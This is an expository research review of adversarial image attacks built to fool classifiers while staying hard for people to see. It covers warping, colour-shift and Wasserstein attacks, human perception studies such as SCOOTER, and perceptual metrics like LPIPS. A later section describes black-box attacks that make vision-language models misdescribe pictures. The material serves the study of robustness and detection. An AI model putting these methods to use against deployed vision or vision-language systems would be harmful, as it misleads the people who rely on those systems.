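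stAdv produced the chosen label for at least 99.95% of digits on three MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 99.56% of images against ResNet-32 and 98.84% against a much larger network, a wide ResNet-34. As with PerC-AL, nothing caps the distortion, so it matters more how far the images had to bend, and Xiao and colleagues show that mainly through sample pictures.

Plots of the flow fields show the largest displacements near edges. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike, whether the target label was a goldfish, a dog or a cat. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that edges matter for misleading classifiers. They may be right, but moving pixels within an area of uniform colour doesn't change the image, so an attack of this kind would concentrate on edges whatever the classifier relied on.

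### stAdv against defended networks

Xiao and colleagues also tested their images on networks with three kinds of adversarial training, all against pixel changes. The table gives success rates for the networks trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. FGSM is the single gradient step of Goodfellow and colleagues, and C&W the attack of Carlini and Wagner:

| Network | FGSM | C&W | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
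| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 48.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.8% |
| MNIST, model C | 2.1% | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

The comparison favours stAdv, because the two pixel attacks had to stay within the L∞ budget used to train the networks, while stAdv had no budget. The images also seem to have been made on undefended networks and then transferred, rather than made by attacking the defended networks directly, because the pixel attacks' success rates on the wide network are close to what Mądry and colleagues found for transferred images and far below what they found for direct attacks.

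Attacks that warp the image directly are more effective. In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments, one such attack, stAdv, had a success rate of at least 81% against an L∞-trained network.

Blurring helps a little if the attacker doesn't expect it. After Xiao and colleagues averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a 3-by-3 square, the networks gave the right label for between 45% and 80% of the stAdv images. When they included the blur in the search for adversarial images, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

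### What viewers of stAdv images said

For their human study, Xiao and colleagues made 600 altered photographs that fooled Inception V3. They tuned the weight $\tau$ to keep the deformation as small as possible. Online workers saw an altered photograph beside its original for two seconds, then had unlimited time to pick the more realistic one. The 93 workers gave 2,740 answers and picked the altered version 47.01% (±1.96 points) of the time.

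If the workers could not tell the two apart, the figure would be 50%, which is just outside the margin. By the same calculation as for cAdv's study, the workers spotted about 6% of the altered pictures. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the images are "almost indistinguishable from natural images". The result supports that for a two-second look, but the workers were asked about realism, not whether the two pictures differed.

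### Chroma-shift: moving only the colour

Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, warp a picture's colours but leave its pattern of light and dark in place. People see fine detail much better in brightness than in colour, which is why image and video compression has long stored colour more coarsely.

The attack converts the picture to YUV. Y is a weighted sum of red, green and blue that approximates brightness, and U and V record how far blue and red depart from it. The attack then applies a flow field to U and V, recombines them with the unchanged Y, and converts the result to RGB. Like stAdv, it uses gradients to adjust the flow, but it has no smoothness penalty.

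Suppose an orange pixel of (200, 100, 50) sits next to a white one, and the flow samples the point halfway between them. An ordinary warp averages the two pixels and gives (228, 178, 153), a pale peach, which raises the relative luminance from 0.22 to 0.51. Chroma-shift averages only the colour and gives (162, 112, 87), a duller orange with a relative luminance of 0.20. The luminance still changes slightly because Y leaves out the correction for how image files store light. The colour spills over the object's outline, but the outline stays sharp.

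A *subpixel* version of the attack keeps each displacement below one pixel along either axis. Aydin and colleagues compared both versions with stAdv and C&W, using two learned distances, LPIPS and DISTS, for which lower scores mean more similar images. The second dataset consists of ImageNet-style photographs from a 2017 competition:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: fooled | LPIPS | DISTS | Competition photographs: fooled | LPIPS | DISTS |
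|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma-shift, subpixel | 88.8% | 0.006 | 0.019 | 86.8% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Chroma-shift, unrestricted | 98.1% | 0.009 | 0.023 | 96.1% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| stAdv | 97.3% | 0.021 | 0.048 | 98.8% | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| C&W | 100% | 0.006 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.013 | 0.009 |

The unrestricted version fooled the model on about as many images as stAdv did, at less than half the LPIPS distance. Its advantage over C&W is much less clear. On CIFAR-10, C&W matched the subpixel version on both distances and fooled the model on every image. The distances are also averaged only over images that fooled the model, so the subpixel averages leave out the 11% to 13% that were hardest to attack.

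Aydin and colleagues then asked 77 people to compare pairs of pictures made from ten photographs. One picture was always the original. The other was the same picture again, a chroma-shifted version or an stAdv version, and participants could look for as long as they liked before deciding whether the two were the same. They answered "the same" for 87.01% of the identical pairs, 77.53% of the chroma-shift pairs and 50.51% of the stAdv pairs. (The paper counts 1,860 answers, but 77 people judging 30 pairs each makes 2,310, and the percentages fit the larger number better.)

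People called 13% of identical pairs different, so some of their other "different" answers were false alarms too. Allowing for that, participants noticed about 11% of the chroma-shifts and 42% of the stAdv warps. The 42% is far higher than the 6% from stAdv's own study, which showed images for two seconds. Participants here had unlimited time and were asked directly about distortion. Aydin and colleagues also used their own implementation of stAdv and a small sample of ten photographs. Still, the gap shows that whether people find images indistinguishable can depend greatly on viewing time.

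The ranking of the attacks also changed on adversarially trained networks. Unrestricted chroma-shift fooled three such networks 67% to 95% of the time, C&W 66% to 91%, and stAdv only 27% to 74%. Xiao and colleagues had found that stAdv fooled defended networks far more often than C&W did. The most likely reason for the reversal is that Aydin and colleagues attacked the defended networks directly.

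Converting the picture to grey should remove nearly all of the attack, as it did for cAdv, but it lowered accuracy on untouched pictures from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on the competition photographs. The attack also needs colour, so Aydin and colleagues left out 1,467 CIFAR-10 images and 97 competition photographs that had too little. In later work, Aydin and Temizel (2023) mention that adversarial images could be useful in CAPTCHAs, where a picture should be easy for people to recognise and hard for a program.

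### Wasserstein distance: the cost of moving light

Unlike a pixel norm, the *Wasserstein distance*, also called the earth mover's distance, measures how much light has to travel and how far. It treats an image as a heap of light spread over the pixels, scaled so that the total is 1. A plan $\Pi$ states how much light $\Pi_{ij}$ goes from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one image into the other:

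$$W(x, x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j.$$

This earth mover's distance measures the movement of light between places in the picture, whereas the one Sen and colleagues tested measures the movement of pixels between brightness levels in a histogram.

Take a strip of four pixels with 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the light:

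| Altered strip | What moves | Wasserstein | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 of the light, by one pixel | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.3 of the light, by three pixels | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.3 |

Moving the bright spot to the next pixel gives a smaller Wasserstein distance than moving half of its extra light to the far end of the strip, but larger L2 and L∞ distances.

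*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) uses projected gradient descent with a limit on the Wasserstein distance. Bringing an image back within that limit is hard because the program has to find both the image and a plan for moving light between pixels. For one colour channel of a 32-by-32 picture, the full plan has more than a million entries. The attack therefore lets light move only within a 5-by-5 square around each pixel, which leaves at most 25 entries per pixel, and solves an approximate version of the problem.

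With a budget of 0.1, equivalent to moving a tenth of the image's light by one pixel, the attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training with the same attack raised accuracy at that budget to 76% but lowered accuracy on untouched images to 80.7%. In a smaller network with guaranteed resistance to L∞ changes of up to 2/255, the attack lowered accuracy from 66% to 61%.

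This carry-over from L∞ training is surprising because such training gave no protection against rotation, and this attack is also supposed to move parts of the image. In the CIFAR-10 examples, no pixel changed by more than 0.165 in total across its three colours, so the attack was making faint changes in place rather than bending outlines, which may explain the carry-over.

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) showed that the approximation had made the attack much too weak. With an exact way of pulling images back within the budget, the attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network to 3.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.005, a twentieth of the earlier one. The older method, even after tuning, left accuracy at 65.6% at that budget. A network trained with the older attack kept only 41.2% accuracy against the stronger ones, so the 76% is weak evidence of real resistance.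 Wong and colleagues had noted that their attack's changes follow the shapes in the picture. Wu and colleagues traced this to the approximation and found that the exact attack moves only a few pixels.

The definition also requires both images to contain the same total light, so the distance doesn't apply when a picture gets brighter or when software clips values above the maximum. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) revises the definition to cover all images.

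A more serious weakness is that the distance can be small for a visible local smear. The distance adds up the movement of light over the whole picture, so an attacker can concentrate all the allowed change in one spot. Sliding a white digit on a black background by one pixel gives a distance of exactly 1, because all the light moves one pixel, yet few viewers would notice. Smearing a quarter of the digit's light by two pixels gives a distance of at most 0.5, although it could blur a whole stroke. A limit of 0.5 therefore rules out the shift but allows the smear.

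Wong and colleagues encountered the same property when they considered provable defences. Even a small Wasserstein budget is enough to move all of any single pixel's intensity to its neighbours. Many proofs start from the range of values that each pixel can take, and under such a budget that range is too wide to be useful.

### Where a warp shows

Neither user study reports which pictures gave the warp away, but a viewer without the original can probably still detect a bend in something whose shape they already know. Door frames, horizons and shelves should be straight, so a wobble of a pixel or two may be noticeable there but not in fur or leaves. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) links bent lines to lower attack success. It compares ways of transforming a picture while computing an attack's gradients. A change of perspective, which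 keeps lines straight, gave an average success rate of 80.7%, while two flexible warps stayed below 75% and 70%. The paper attributes their lower rates to the damage they do to lines and objects.

Warping is probably even easier to notice in printed text. If a letter's strokes are two pixels wide, moving one side by a pixel changes their thickness by half, and readers can compare them with the neighbouring letters. Faces are also risky to warp, because a slight movement at the corner of an eye or mouth can change the expression. Warping is harder to notice in handwriting. Xiao and colleagues point out that handwritten digits already vary in the way that stAdv deforms them, so a bent 4 looks like a 4 written by someone else.

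An attacker can avoid or disguise some of these distortions. *SSTA* (2023) uses a mask to warp only the most prominent region, so straight lines elsewhere are not bent. Chroma-shift keeps all outlines in place, though coloured lettering on a plain background may gain a faint fringe. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026), which attacks vision-language models, warps the picture to look wrinkled and adds slight shading to match. In a photograph of a poster or a T-shirt, a viewer might mistake the bent lines for creases.

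## Do people notice the changes?

Of the attacks that make large colour changes, only cAdv came with a user study, in which viewers had three seconds to pick the more realistic of two pictures. Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people a more direct question, showing them one picture at a time and having them rate how modified it seemed. For each of the six attacks tested, including the HSV colour shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF), people rated the altered pictures as much more modified than ordinary photographs.

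The study, SCOOTER, measures whether someone who sees only the altered picture suspects an edit. It doesn't measure whether people can tell the picture from its original, as the just-noticeable-difference experiments of Sen and colleagues did. With $R(x)$ for the rating that a picture receives, an attack is imperceptible within a tolerance $\Delta$ if

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\big| \le \Delta,$$

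where the averages run over people and pictures.

### Who rated the pictures, and how

Participants signed up through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each experiment tested one attack and went through the same stages:

1. *Colour vision.* Participants looked at five test plates, most with a digit hidden among coloured dots, and had to get all five right.
2. *Comprehension.* They read a short explanation of how people edit photographs. They then saw six pairs of pictures, each with one untouched photograph and one that the researchers had edited by hand, and had to find the edited picture in at least five.
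3. *Rating.* They rated 106 pictures in random order on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) through 0 (unsure) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty were untouched photographs, 50 came from the attack, and six were attention checks.
4. *Attention.* Three of the checks were heavily corrupted photographs, and the other three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more was excluded.

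The colour test matters because colour-blind viewers may miss a recolouring and so make an attack seem harder to notice than it is. Of the 128 people invited to the HSV colour-shift experiment, 17 failed the test, although all had declared normal colour vision. Some of them may not have been paying attention, since many never chose the option "I don't see a digit". After all the checks, 74 of the 128 remained.

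The untouched photographs came from a set of 2,966 that Fazlija and colleagues picked from ImageNet. Each shows a single labelled object. The researchers removed or cropped pictures with watermarks, coloured borders or filters. The attacked model was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. It classified all these photographs correctly, and the only attacked pictures shown to participants were ones it had misclassified.

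These viewers probably noticed more than someone scrolling through a website would, because they were looking for edits. The study's title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", its instructions listed unnatural colours as a sign of editing, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Excluding the attention checks, half the pictures came from an attack, and participants spent an average of 6.8 seconds on each.

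### Why finding no difference is not enough

Most studies test for a difference by calculating how likely a gap at least as large as the one measured would be if there were no real difference. If this probability (the *p-value*) is below 0.05, they report a difference. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that an attack is imperceptible, because a study can miss a real difference if it had too few participants or if they answered carelessly. Treating a high p-value as proof would make it easier for worse studies to conclude that an attack is invisible.

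To support a claim of imperceptibility, researchers have to show that the gap is small. They first choose a margin, the largest gap that they would still treat as no difference in practice. SCOOTER uses 0.2 rating points. Write $d$ for the average rating of untouched photographs minus the average rating of attacked ones. The method of *two one-sided tests* then tries to rule out both ways of exceeding the margin:

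$$d < -0.2 \quad \text{(attacked pictures look more real)}, \qquad d > 0.2 \quad \text{(untouched photographs look more real)}.$$

The attack passes only if both p-values are below 0.05. In a large sample, this means $(d + 0.2)/s$ must be above about 1.65 and $(d - 0.2)/s$ below about −1.65, where $s$ is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the measured gap.

Three invented studies show how the results can differ from those of an ordinary test:

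| Study | Gap $d$ | Standard error $s$ | Ordinary test | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and noisy | 0.10 | 0.25 | No difference found | 1.2 and −0.4: not equivalent |
| Large, tiny gap | 0.05 | 0.02 | Difference found | 12.5 and −7.5: equivalent |
| Large, wide gap | 2.00 | 0.10 | Difference found | 22 and 18: not equivalent |

The small study fails the equivalence test but also finds no difference, so it supports no conclusion. Failing the equivalence test therefore doesn't prove that people can see the changes. In the study with the wide gap, people clearly can see them. Its test value of 18 is so far above the −1.65 cutoff that the p-value rounds to 1.000. The p-value for the opposite claim, that the gap is larger than 0.2, is 1 minus this, or practically zero.

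Each SCOOTER participant rated a different random selection of pictures. Some people are more suspicious than others, and some photographs look odd without any editing. Fazlija and colleagues therefore first fitted a *linear mixed-effects model*, a statistical model that separates these influences from the effect of the attack, and then ran the two tests on its estimate.

### Where the margin of 0.2 comes from

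Fazlija and colleagues derived the margin from their first three experiments, which tested the colour attacks. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each experiment and calculated each group's average rating for the untouched photographs. These averages varied most in the HSV experiment, where they ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, with an overall average of 0.92. The choice of raters alone can therefore shift the average by about 0.2.

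The margin describes how much the averages vary, not how large a gap has to be before it matters. Suppose people rate an attacked picture 0.9 when they notice nothing and −1.7 when they notice the edit. An attack could stay within the margin only if people noticed the edit in fewer than about 8% of its pictures, since 0.2 / 2.6 is about 0.08. Whether 8% is too many depends on what the attacker wants to do. Fazlija and colleagues chose the margin after seeing the data from those three experiments, but no result was close enough for this to be a problem.

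### What the ratings showed

None was. Besides the three colour attacks, the study covered three that use diffusion-based image generators. DiffAttack changes the compressed version of a picture inside the generator and tries to preserve its structure. AdvPP generates pictures that are likely both to get a wrong label and to keep the content of the original. ACA searches among the pictures that the generator can produce for one that the classifier gets wrong. The last column gives the untouched photographs' average rating minus that of the attacked pictures:

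| Attack | Success rate | Rating, attacked | Rating, untouched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSV colour shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

People readily notice the changes, at least when they are looking for them. For all six attacks, the test for ruling out a gap above 0.2 gave a p-value of 1.000. Even AdvPP, which did best, would have needed a margin more than five times as wide to pass.

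Each attack left different signs of modification. NCF often laid strong, unrealistic colour over the whole picture, while cAdv left distinct patches of colour. The HSV colour shifts were subtler and tended towards grey, probably because the search allows larger changes in saturation the longer it runs, and it runs long against a robust model. DiffAttack smoothed textures and garbled written text, and AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds. ACA produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. Participants rated only how modified a picture looked and didn't say what it showed, so the study doesn't establish that people would still give ACA's pictures the original label.

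The untouched photographs scored only about 1 on a scale that goes up to 2, so people had doubts about those too. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, the untouched photographs scored even lower, and participants spent over 8 seconds on each picture instead of about 6. Fazlija and colleagues take this as a further sign that the two attacks are harder to spot, because people had to examine every picture more closely. It also makes small differences between attacks hard to interpret, because each experiment had different participants and the attacked pictures affected how they judged the untouched ones. AdvPP's lead is large enough to take seriously, but the 0.13 gap between NCF and cAdv is not.

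The best pictures are also more convincing than an average rating suggests. AdvPP's average is about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified", so people may still have taken a fair number of its pictures for real. An attacker who needs only one convincing picture could generate many and choose among them by eye. SCOOTER tests an attack program's typical output, not pictures selected in this way.

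In the cAdv experiment, Fazlija and colleagues also included seven people who had got only four of the six comprehension pairs right, but this only moved the average for attacked pictures from −1.67 to −1.65. The participants were younger than the general population, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented, but no age group gave ratings that would change the verdict. More seriously, the paper reports no control that should pass the test, such as photographs with pixel changes too small to see. Nothing has passed yet, so the only evidence that the test would pass an attack people can't see comes from the simulations.

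### Are the strongest attacks the most visible?

Results from Fazlija and colleagues suggest a loose trade-off between an attack's success rate and how well it hides its changes, although the researchers conclude that the two do not correlate. Of the six attacks, NCF had the highest success rate and was the most visible, while AdvPP had the lowest and was the least visible. Ranking the attacks by success and by visibility gives a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order.

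A seventh experiment with 50 more people fits the pattern. It tested GA-DMI-FSA, which makes its pictures using a set of other networks, without access to the victim model, and keeps the change as small as it can. Its attacked pictures scored −0.52, the same as AdvPP's, and the untouched photographs scored 0.49. Only 108 of the 2,966 pictures (3.6%) fooled the victim model. With this attack included, the rank correlation rises to 0.89. Seven attacks that weren't chosen at random can't establish a general rule, but none of them both fooled this model often and went unnoticed.

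Success and visibility are only loosely related, though. People found cAdv's changes almost as obvious as NCF's, although cAdv succeeded a third as often. ACA fooled the classifier three times as often as the HSV colour shift did, but people rated the two similarly for visibility. A badly designed attack can be conspicuous and still rarely succeed.

Fazlija and colleagues looked for the same link among the pictures from each attack. They counted how many of four ordinary classifiers each attacked picture fooled. The correlation between this count and the picture's human rating was close to zero for every attack, ranging from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. They conclude that fooling several models and fooling people are largely separate goals. But most pictures received only a few ratings. NCF's pictures averaged fewer than two each and DiffAttack's just over two. An average of two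 or so ratings is too unreliable to show a moderate correlation.

### How a robust victim changes the pictures

Adversarial training against pixel changes makes a network resist the smallest changes, so an attack usually has to alter the image more than it would to fool an ordinary network. Fazlija and colleagues chose a robust network for this reason, as a harder and more realistic test. The drawback is that their pictures are harder to compare with those published by the attacks' inventors, which were mostly made for ordinary networks. Fazlija and colleagues observe that the inventors' pictures have the same kinds of flaws as their own, but less pronounced. They suggest that the inventors may have picked good examples, or that the robust network forced larger changes.

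The cAdv results show how much may depend on such choices. In the study by Bhattad and colleagues, where the attack targeted an ordinary ResNet-50, workers spotted only about 5% of the altered pictures. SCOOTER's participants rated cAdv's pictures close to "definitely modified" on average. Their pictures were made to fool a more robust model, but they also had more time, practice at finding edits and a question that asked about modification. Without their ratings of pictures made to fool an ordinary network, it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

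Fazlija and colleagues also tested the finished pictures on other classifiers, but those pictures were made to beat the robust network. The finding that people notice the changes therefore applies to attacks on a model with some resistance. The same programs might often fool an unprotected model with changes that fewer people would notice.

Success rates also depend on the model and the photographs. Hosseini and Poovendran's HSV colour shift fooled an L∞-trained network on at least 90% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly, but succeeded only 14.2% of the time in SCOOTER. One likely reason is that SCOOTER's photographs are larger. Fazlija and colleagues also favoured photographs that the attacked model classified with the highest confidence, which makes every attack harder.

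### Can GPT-4o replace the raters?

A SCOOTER experiment costs about £215, so a cheaper first check would be useful. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the same instructions as the participants and had it rate every picture on the same scale. This check would cost at most about $4.90 per attack.

GPT-4o gave a positive rating to 95.8% of the untouched photographs, so it raised few false alarms. The share of attacked pictures that it rated as modified varied widely:

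| Attack | Flagged by GPT-4o | Average rating, GPT-4o | Average rating, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSV colour shift | 89.1% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| NCF | 94.7% | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 | −1.16 |

GPT-4o caught about nine in ten recoloured pictures but missed most of AdvPP's, which it rated as more likely real than not. People leaned towards rating AdvPP's pictures as not real. If GPT-4o flags most of an attack's pictures, people will probably notice them too, so there is little point in paying for a human study. If it misses most of them, as with AdvPP, people may still notice. Newer models may do better on such pictures, but someone would have to check them against human ratings.

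### Why automatic scores ranked the most visible attack best

Papers on new attacks often use automatic quality scores to support the claim that their images look natural. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight such measures into one ranking by giving each attack points for its place on each measure. NCF, which people rated as the most modified, came first with 31 points out of a possible 40. The next two attacks had 21, AdvPP had 17, and ACA came last with 11.

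One of the eight, the *Fréchet distance*, is a variant of the score most often used for image generators. It runs a large number of pictures through a neural network and compares the average and spread of the resulting features with those of real photographs. A lower distance should mean more realistic pictures. The table also shows the *kernel distance*, which compares the features in another way, and TOPIQ, which compares each altered picture with its original and gives higher scores to better ones. The number of pictures follows from the success rates:

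| Attack | Rating by people | Pictures, about | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | TOPIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 240 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.359 |
| HSV colour shift | −1.06 | 420 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.458 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.278 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1,340 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.391 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 910 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.299 |
| NCF | −1.69 | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.346 |

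The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in exactly the opposite order to people, probably in part because the attacks have different numbers of pictures. It tends to be too high for small samples, and the two attacks with the fewest pictures have the highest distances. The kernel distance doesn't have this bias, and it ranks the HSV colour shift and AdvPP first, the two attacks that people rated most real. *Coverage*, another of the eight measures, counts how many real photographs have an attacked picture similar to them. An attack that succeeds on nearly every photograph will score well however its pictures look, so NCF's first place on coverage may partly reflect its success rate.

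Even without this problem, the scores are poor substitutes for human judgement. The kernel distance gives NCF a much better score than DiffAttack, although people found NCF's pictures more obviously modified than DiffAttack's. TOPIQ came closest to people's ratings overall, but it scored AdvPP and NCF almost the same. Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 measures of this kind with human ratings picture by picture. TOPIQ reached a correlation of 0.46 for the HSV colour shift but at most 0.27 for any other attack, and no measure tracked the human ratings across all six attacks.

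### Two user studies from 2026

Changes kept within a pixel limit can also be visible. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes M-Attack-V2, which makes a vision-language model describe a picture as if it showed something else. Without access to that model, the attack changes the pixels, within an L∞ limit, so that several other networks produce similar features for the altered picture and a chosen target picture.

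Participants saw 25 attacked and 25 clean pictures in random order and labelled each as "perturbed" or "clean". With a limit of 16/255, they flagged 42% of the attacked pictures and 2% of the clean ones. With a limit of 8/255, they flagged 27.4% and 6.9%. Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the attacked pictures passed at the higher limit even though people were looking for changes, but people still flagged attacked pictures at 21 times the rate for clean ones. Allowing for false alarms, people noticed about 41% of the changes at the higher limit and 22% at the lower one.

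Halving the limit made the attack harder to see. It also lowered the success rate, from 94% to 69% on Gemini 3.8 Flash but only from 100% to 98% on Grok 4.7.

In a separate experiment, ten people saw 40 pictures and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They had been told that half were clean, but all 40 came from attacks, ten from each of four. They picked 32% of the M-Attack-V2 pictures and 84% of those from AnyAttack, an older method. These percentages only rank the four attacks, because participants had to pick half the pictures however visible the changes were.

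Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, asked eight people whether single pictures were "original or modified". Their attack, LTA, compresses a picture with part of the image generator Stable Diffusion, alters the compressed version and expands it again. They compared it with DiffAttack and two attacks that change pixels directly, GI-FGSM and P2FA. The success rates are averages over nine classifiers, for pictures made on an ordinary ResNet-50:

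| Pictures | Judged modified | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.5% | – |
| DiffAttack | 43.0% | 51.1% |
| GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 52.2% |
| LTA | 81.0% | 89.9% |
| P2FA | 88.5% | 83.4% |

DiffAttack was the hardest to spot and also had the lowest success rate. GI-FGSM's success rate was barely higher, and its changes were nearly twice as visible. Shaar and colleagues treat the study as only a rough indication because it was small. People wrongly flagged 8.5% of clean pictures, which is the right baseline for judging DiffAttack. The paper gives 50% as the chance level, which could make DiffAttack's changes look almost invisible. After the same allowance for false alarms, people noticed about 38% of them.

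LTA also has a nominal limit of 16/255, but the program penalises larger changes rather than forbidding them. Its pictures had an average *PSNR* (a logarithmic measure of pixel error, where higher means less error) of 22.3. The average would have been at least 24.0 if every picture had kept to the limit, so at least some went beyond it. The nominal limit therefore doesn't make LTA comparable with M-Attack-V2, whose limit is strict.

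### Why the studies can't be ranked together

The similar flagging rates for M-Attack-V2 (42%) and DiffAttack (43%) do not show that the two attacks hide their changes about equally well. One group of participants looked for "perturbed" pictures and the other for "modified" ones. The groups also saw different photographs and differed in how readily they suspected a clean one. The attacks had different goals too, since M-Attack-V2 had to make vision-language models identify a particular target, while DiffAttack only had to make a classifier give any wrong label.

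Shaar and colleagues and SCOOTER both tested DiffAttack and got very different results. In the study by Shaar and colleagues, eight people judged 57% of its pictures to be original when the victim was an ordinary network. SCOOTER's participants gave its pictures an average rating of −1.39 when the victim was robust. An average rating can't be converted into a percentage of pictures noticed, but one so close to −2 makes it unlikely that most of the pictures passed as real. The robust victim is a likely reason for the difference, though the participants and their instructions also differed.

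A fair ranking of attacks by how noticeable they are would need the same photographs, target model and question for every attack, with participants assigned to attacks at random. It would also need a common success rate, because an attack can make less noticeable changes if it fools the model less often. SCOOTER comes closest, with one set of photographs, one target model and one question, but its attacks' success rates ranged from 8% to 92%.

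### Attacks that SCOOTER left out

SCOOTER did not test PerC-AL, ReColorAdv or any rotation, so its results don't apply to them. Fazlija and colleagues excluded attacks that limit perceived colour difference, such as PerC-AL, because they consider such limits a restriction on the attack's strength. PerC-AL makes much smaller changes than NCF, so it might well pass the equivalence test, at least on an ordinary network. On a robust network it needs larger changes, which people might notice.

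ReColorAdv is harder to predict. It shifts similar colours together and by a limited amount, so it should leave fewer of the patches and garish tints that people noticed in cAdv and NCF images. But the HSV colour shift also treats the whole picture alike, and people still rated its results as probably modified. Without a study, we can't tell whether ReColorAdv's tighter limit on colour is enough to hide the changes or whether people would notice slightly wrong skin tones.

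The rating question would need rewording for rotations. SCOOTER instructs participants to rate a picture as real if it looks like it came straight from a camera. Under that rule, participants could rate a rotated photograph without black corners as real even if they clearly saw the tilt.

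## Can a learned distance stand in for human judgement?

CIEDE2000 compares only colours, and structural similarity, which compares patterns, fails when anything moves. A distance learned from human choices might cope with noise, recolouring and warps. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which is built from the internal features of an image classifier.

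A distance computed from a network's features does not necessarily match human judgement. Sen and colleagues found that distances in the last hidden layer of Inception V3 were a poor guide to what people notice. LPIPS instead uses features from several layers and gives each one a weight.

### From features to a distance

The program computes LPIPS in four steps:

1. Run both images through the same network and record its responses at several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of numbers, one per feature.
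2. Scale each list so that its length is 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by the weight of its feature, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula, this is

$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat y^{\,l}_{ij} - \hat y'^{\,l}_{ij}) \big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat y^{\,l}_{ij}$ and $\hat y'^{\,l}_{ij}$ are the scaled lists for the two images at position $(i,j)$ of layer $l$. The layer has $H_l \times W_l$ positions, $w_l$ holds its weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature.

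Take one layer with one position and two features, weighted 1 and 0.5:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3 | 4 |
| Altered image | 4 | 3 |
| Original, scaled to length 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Altered, scaled to length 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Difference | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Difference times weight | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Squared | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The distance is 0.05. If the alteration had doubled both responses, to 6 and 8, the scaled lists would be identical and the distance would be zero. LPIPS therefore depends on the relative strengths of the features at each place, not on their overall strength.

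The weights come from human choices. Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, asked which version was closer to the original, and collected about 484,000 answers. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, shifts of colour and lightness, warps, and the output of image-processing programs. Training then adjusts the weights so that the version people judged closer tends to get the smaller distance, while the network stays fixed. For the VGG network, that leaves only 1,472 weights to fit.

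Without fitted weights, AlexNet's features matched 68.9% of people's choices, compared with 63.2% for L2 and 63.1% for structural similarity. Random guessing would match 50%, and one person agrees with another 73.9% of the time, so the features closed about half the gap between L2 and a human judge. Fitting the weights raised the match by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the output of real image-processing programs.

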